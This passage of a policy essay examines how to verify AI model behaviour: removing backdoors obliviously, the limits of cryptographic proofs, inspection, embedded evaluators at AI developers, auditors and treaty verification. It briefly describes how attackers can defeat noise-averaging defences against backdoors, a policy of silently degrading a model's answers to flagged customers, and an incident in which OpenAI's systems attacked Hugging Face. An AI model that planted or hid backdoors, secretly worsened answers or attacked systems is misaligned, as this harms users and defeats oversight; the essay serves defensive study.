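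The defender first has to get those examples, and Kaneko doesn't show how to find them. The result also doesn't cover backdoors planted through the random numbers, direct changes to the weights, or training texts designed around a secret key. A full proof of training that used a seed from the auditor would rule out the first two, because the developer could no longer choose the random numbers or edit the weights between updates.

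### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that remove a backdoor without looking for it, and compares them to handwashing, which removes germs that nobody can see.

Suppose a model should give a dose of 2 milligrams per kilogram, but a backdoor makes it answer 500 milligrams for a patient who weighs exactly 61.7 kilograms. The hospital splits the weight at random, say into 40.2 and 21.5, and asks about each part. The model answers 80.4 and 43, which add up to the correct dose, 123.4 milligrams. Because the split is random, an attacker who knows which patient to target still can't predict which weights the hospital will ask about. If the model is wrong for 1% of weights and each part looks like a random weight, at least one answer will be wrong in no more than 2% of splits. The hospital repeats this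 with other splits and takes the median result.

This works because the correct dose follows a straight line. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results where the true answers lie close to a straight line, a polynomial or certain simple yes-or-no rules. Their methods assume nothing about the model's inner workings, but they prove that no method can work without some assumption about the true answers. No known rule of this kind predicts whether a blood thinner is safe for a patient who takes nine other drugs.

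A more general defence averages the model's answers over many small random changes to the input. The 2022 backdoor paper found that this works when the random changes are larger than the change that triggers the backdoor. An attacker who knows the size of the random changes can design a backdoor triggered by a larger change. An attacker who wants to harm one particular patient can also corrupt the answers for all similar files, so that averaging returns the attacker's answer.

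## What must people and institutions still vouch for?

Suppose the hospital gets every proof it could ask for, showing that the committed model read all forty pages under the agreed system prompt, wrote its answer with the agreed seed, and got its exam score with the same weights. The provider may still keep a log of the doctor's questions on another machine. The exam may have tested the wrong skills, and the provider may stop answering tomorrow. If a patient dies after a wrong dose, somebody still has to find out why and compensate the family.

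### Claims that something did not happen

An ordinary computer can't prove that it has deleted notes it could read, because a provider with a hidden copy can send the same messages as one without. The same argument defeats a promise to keep no side log, no second copy of a customer's weights or no secret model elsewhere. It also covers tests that involve chance. Let *V* be everything the hospital receives from the provider, including the times at which answers and proofs arrive. If the cheating happens on a spare machine that never contacts the hospital, *V* follows the same probabilities for an honest and a cheating provider, so for any test *T*,

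Pr[*T* accepts the honest provider] = Pr[*T* accepts the cheating provider].

A test that passes 99% of honest providers also passes 99% of these cheats. Better cryptography can't help, because this is true however the test works and however fast the hospital's computer is.

A provider that lies about which weights produced an answer is easier to catch, because it has to send a proof of a false equation, which an honest provider would never send. Some backdoors are an intermediate case because the altered weights differ from honestly trained ones, but no efficient test can tell them apart.

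The best reply is to collect evidence that doesn't come from the provider. Suppose an inspector watches technicians build a machine, load a developer's weights onto it and lock the door. The inspector also controls the only cable leading out. If the cable carries at most 100 kilobytes a second, which is plenty for text, 140 gigabytes of weights would take more than two weeks to leave, even if the machine sent nothing else. Metering also helps detect secret models. A data centre with 1,000 GPUs has 24,000 GPU-hours a day to use. If proofs and records account for 23,000 of them, the inspector can ask about the rest and use a power meter to check whether those chips were idle.

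These methods work because they let the inspector tell an honest provider from a cheating one. Attestation works similarly, with the chip limiting what the provider can do and the chip maker taking the inspector's place. But an inspector can vouch only for the places and times they inspect. Someone may have copied the weights a week before the inspector arrived, or may own a second, undisclosed data centre.

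### Witnesses and standards

A proof can show what a model did with its inputs, but not whether those inputs were true. If a nurse types a patient's weight as 61 kilograms instead of 91, every later proof correctly shows what the model did with 61. The hospital could buy scales that sign their readings, and the proof could include a check of the signature. That would rule out typing errors, though the wrong patient could still be standing on the scales. A second nurse who weighs the patient separately would catch many of these mistakes. More witnesses make an error less likely to go unnoticed, but somebody or something still has to observe the patient.

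A proof can also show that a company followed a rule without showing that the rule is acceptable. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* discusses a policy in the system card (the published safety description) for Anthropic's Claude Fable. If a classifier detected that a customer was using Fable to develop leading language models, which the terms of service forbade, Fable's answers would silently get worse. Anthropic could have committed to the classifier and proved that it degraded answers only to the requests the classifier flagged, but this would not address a customer's objection to being secretly given worse answers.

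Applying a rule takes judgement even when the rule sets a number. In a public document in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version put the central estimate just under two and called a figure above two plausible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the private version and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

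A proof could show that 1.97 follows from committed data, but not whether 1.97 calls for different precautions from 2 or whether this was the right indicator. Valid proofs could also accompany quite different estimates. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main estimate in METR's own later analysis was 1.9, other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

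Proofs can shorten arguments about standards, provided the rule being proved is public. If everyone can check that a developer followed a rule, they only have to argue about the rule, and a critic can propose a different test and ask for a proof of that result too. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), AI policy advocates asked President Trump to publish the voluntary framework under which the federal government reviews the most capable models. A proof that a model had passed an unpublished test would mean little to anyone who didn't already trust whoever wrote the test.

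The people who write official standards also need some independence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the US government's centre for AI standards, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

### Refusals and harm

A verifier can reject a false answer but can't force a provider to send a true one, because any party to a protocol can stop sending messages. A provider may also be forced to stop. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic said that a US government directive had forced it to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Sacra's *Verifiable AI Routers Cannot Prove Execution* reports that the suspension effectively disrupted access worldwide until 30 June. A hospital that relied on Fable 5 could have gone 18 days without a new answer, even if it held a valid proof for every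 earlier one.

Even proving that a refusal took place is hard. The hospital may complain that it got no reply, while the provider insists that it answered and the network lost the message. In 1999 Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner proved that two parties can't guarantee a fair exchange without a trusted third party, because one of them will be the first to hold everything it wanted and can then stop.

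A third party can make refusal expensive, though it can't guarantee that the doctor gets an answer. It could hold a $100 deposit for each urgent question and pay the hospital if no valid answer appeared on a shared record by the deadline. A program on a blockchain could do this without relying on one company.

Backup providers are more useful to her, but a government order could stop them all at once, and a closed model may have only one provider. The safest backup is a copy of an open model on the hospital's own GPU.

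When an answer causes harm, commitments and proofs give investigators some of the evidence they need. Suppose the model recommends a full dose for a patient whose kidneys are failing, and the patient bleeds. A proof can show that the agreed model processed the whole file and gave that answer, which clears the reseller of swapping the model or dropping a page. A court can order the provider to open its commitments and can check that nobody has changed the data since they were made. But the court can't learn from a proof whether the developer tested the model enough, or whether the doctor should have noticed the mistake. Zero knowledge even hinders the investigation, because the proof reveals nothing about why the model made the mistake. Someone needs the legal power to demand the weights, the test results and the staff's emails.

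In simple cases, a program can replace a court by automatically seizing a provider's deposit when the provider sends a false proof or misses a deadline. But it can't assess a patient's injuries or collect more than the deposit. If the injuries cost $2 million and the deposit is $10,000, the patient needs a defendant with money or insurance, and a court that has jurisdiction over that defendant.

Governments have started to demand that developers report their own incidents. In October, the Trump administration's AI task force told developers to do so and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Such reports still depend on a developer noticing the incident and admitting it.

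### Does cryptography move trust or shrink it?

A hospital that stops trusting its provider has to trust the designers of a proof system, the programmers of the verifier, the registry of commitments and the witnesses of a log instead. Sceptics can fairly object that this only moves the trust, and to people the hospital is worse at judging. It knows how to deal with a company that has a contract, a reputation and an address, but not how to assess a theorem about error-correcting codes. The harm could also spread further, because one missing constraint in popular software could expose every hospital that uses the same proof system, whereas a dishonest provider can cheat only its own customers.

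In *verifiable ai inference*, vrypan (2026) proposes that the provider or an independent auditor sign a certificate that names the model and contains hashes of the input and output. vrypan argues that such a certificate is enough for many applications, just as people already install software because they trust the publisher's signature.

Lagrange, which sells DeepProve, objects that such assurances rely on "policy over proof". Lagrange has an interest in that conclusion, but there is a good argument for it. A provider that answers a thousand questions a day has a thousand chances to cheat, and the hospital needs it to be honest every time. The verifier, by contrast, is one program that anyone can examine before the hospital relies on it. If each reviewer misses a flaw half the time, ten independent reviewers will all miss it about once in 1,000. The programmer who wrote the verifier usually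 gains nothing when a provider swaps a model. The hospital can also keep its proofs and recheck them years later with a different verifier.

How much trust this removes depends on whether the reviewers are independent. If all ten look for flaws with the same AI model, they may all miss the same one. Still, the claim that cryptography shrinks the trust required seems stronger for a proof of inference with a public verifier. The hospital doesn't have to understand the theorem about codes, because the provider's competitors and ambitious graduate students have good reasons to find a mistake in it. The sceptics are closer to the truth about attestation, because outsiders can't inspect a chip maker's keys, so having more users doesn't make the keys any safer. If a wrong answer would do little harm, vrypan's certificate from a reputable company may be a better choice than either a proof or attestation.

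### Evaluators inside the companies

Much of what could go wrong at an AI developer happens before any customer sends a question. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that risk often depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how it responds to a warning. It adds that tests of finished models could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The problem arose earlier in development, so a proof of inference for the finished model would not have caught it either.

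Anthropic has therefore given a team from the outside evaluator METR employee-like access, which it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team's six members use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto the publication of METR's risk analysis, as 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, but it can require redactions.

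METR spent eleven weeks studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, held about fifteen interviews with staff and took no payment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to redact evidence, redacted most of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and state whether they depended on anything redacted.

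METR could commit to the redacted evidence by putting each paragraph of the full report into a Merkle tree, along with a random value, and publishing the root with the redacted version. A regulator who later obtained the full report could then confirm that nobody had changed a word. No commitment could replace people's judgment about what the evidence means. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them.

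Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR works in a building that also hosts some of those employees. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Gyges objects that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. METR's disagreement with Anthropic about the warning threshold is some evidence that social ties haven't silenced it. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because an evaluator that depends on a company's permission has a reason to avoid offending that company.

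OpenAI's programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026) names four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026) collects many of their terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | A condition of its work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
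| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, and no publishing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

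OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to that. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant each request for more access, though Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four participants seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

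Transluce will read many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and a commitment could guarantee that OpenAI hadn't removed the embarrassing ones. OpenAI would have to commit to each transcript when the model produced it. Transluce could then pick entries at random, and OpenAI would have to open them or admit that they were missing.

No such tool can cover conversations with staff, because an engineer may mention a test that nobody recorded. These conversations are also where OpenAI keeps the most control. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI provides a formal "attestation", which here means the company's own confirmation, not hardware attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose that. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right to explain the limits of Apollo's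 work as essential.

### The auditors still to come

Outside auditors should soon audit more companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which signed an accord with the White House in September 2026, have now agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is also to form an internal safety team and announce a plan for technical controls by the end of December. By the end of January it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

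Under these dates, an auditor could start work a month before there is a standard to audit against. The companies also set the standards themselves. Their pledges are voluntary and include no deadline for an auditor to finish.

Attestation could spare these auditors some routine checking. If a company promises that a particular program guards access to its weights, the machines that hold the weights could attest every hour that they are running it, while an auditor might visit only twice a year. But the auditor would still have to decide whether the program is strict enough, and whether a manager can get around it by asking a colleague for a copy.

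### Checking an agreement between countries

Governments that agree to limit AI development will want to check each other's compliance. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that the means of checking must exist before negotiations begin, and they point to earlier treaties. Under the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, international inspectors account for nuclear material and visit declared chemical plants. The biological weapons treaty, in force since 1975, has never had a verification system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after signing it.

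Existing rules for AI rely on what developers report about themselves. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of about 10^25 arithmetic operations in training, above which a general-purpose model comes under stricter rules. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25. A developer could report that as four separate runs of 0.95 × 10^25, each below the threshold. Proofs of training would reveal the split, because every run would have to start from committed weights, and after the first run those would match the final weights of the run before.

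Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference could also help verify limits on the pace of AI development, for example by showing that a data centre's chips were busy answering customers and not training a new model. Inspectors would need their own measure of how fast the chips can work. If a GPU can write 400 tokens a second but the operator says it can write only 300, a quarter of its time is free for other work.

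Rival governments may also refuse to rely on each other's chip makers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that auditors install their own devices on the cables between machines, but this still requires trusting whoever guards the devices. Network cards that attest to their own software would be easier to install but weaker against a state that can tamper with the supply chain. Neither option would capture traffic between the chips inside one machine. The same researchers estimate that designing special verification chips would take six to ten years.

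Inspectors can cover many registered chips by checking a random sample. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips keep a record of the weights they work on, which developers would then explain to inspectors. About 10,000 H100s, running at 40% of their rated speed, perform 10^25 operations in a month. If a country secretly used 10,000 of its million registered chips, inspectors who examined 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those used secretly.

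Inspectors who check registered chips would have no chance of finding one that wasn't on the register. Nuclear inspectors met this problem in Iraq, where they checked the declared material through the 1980s while the government ran a secret weapons programme. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would need at least 7 megawatts of power, so satellite images might show its cooling equipment, or an employee might reveal it. Other governments would then have to decide whether to act. Any member of the chemical weapons treaty may demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another member country, but none has ever done so.
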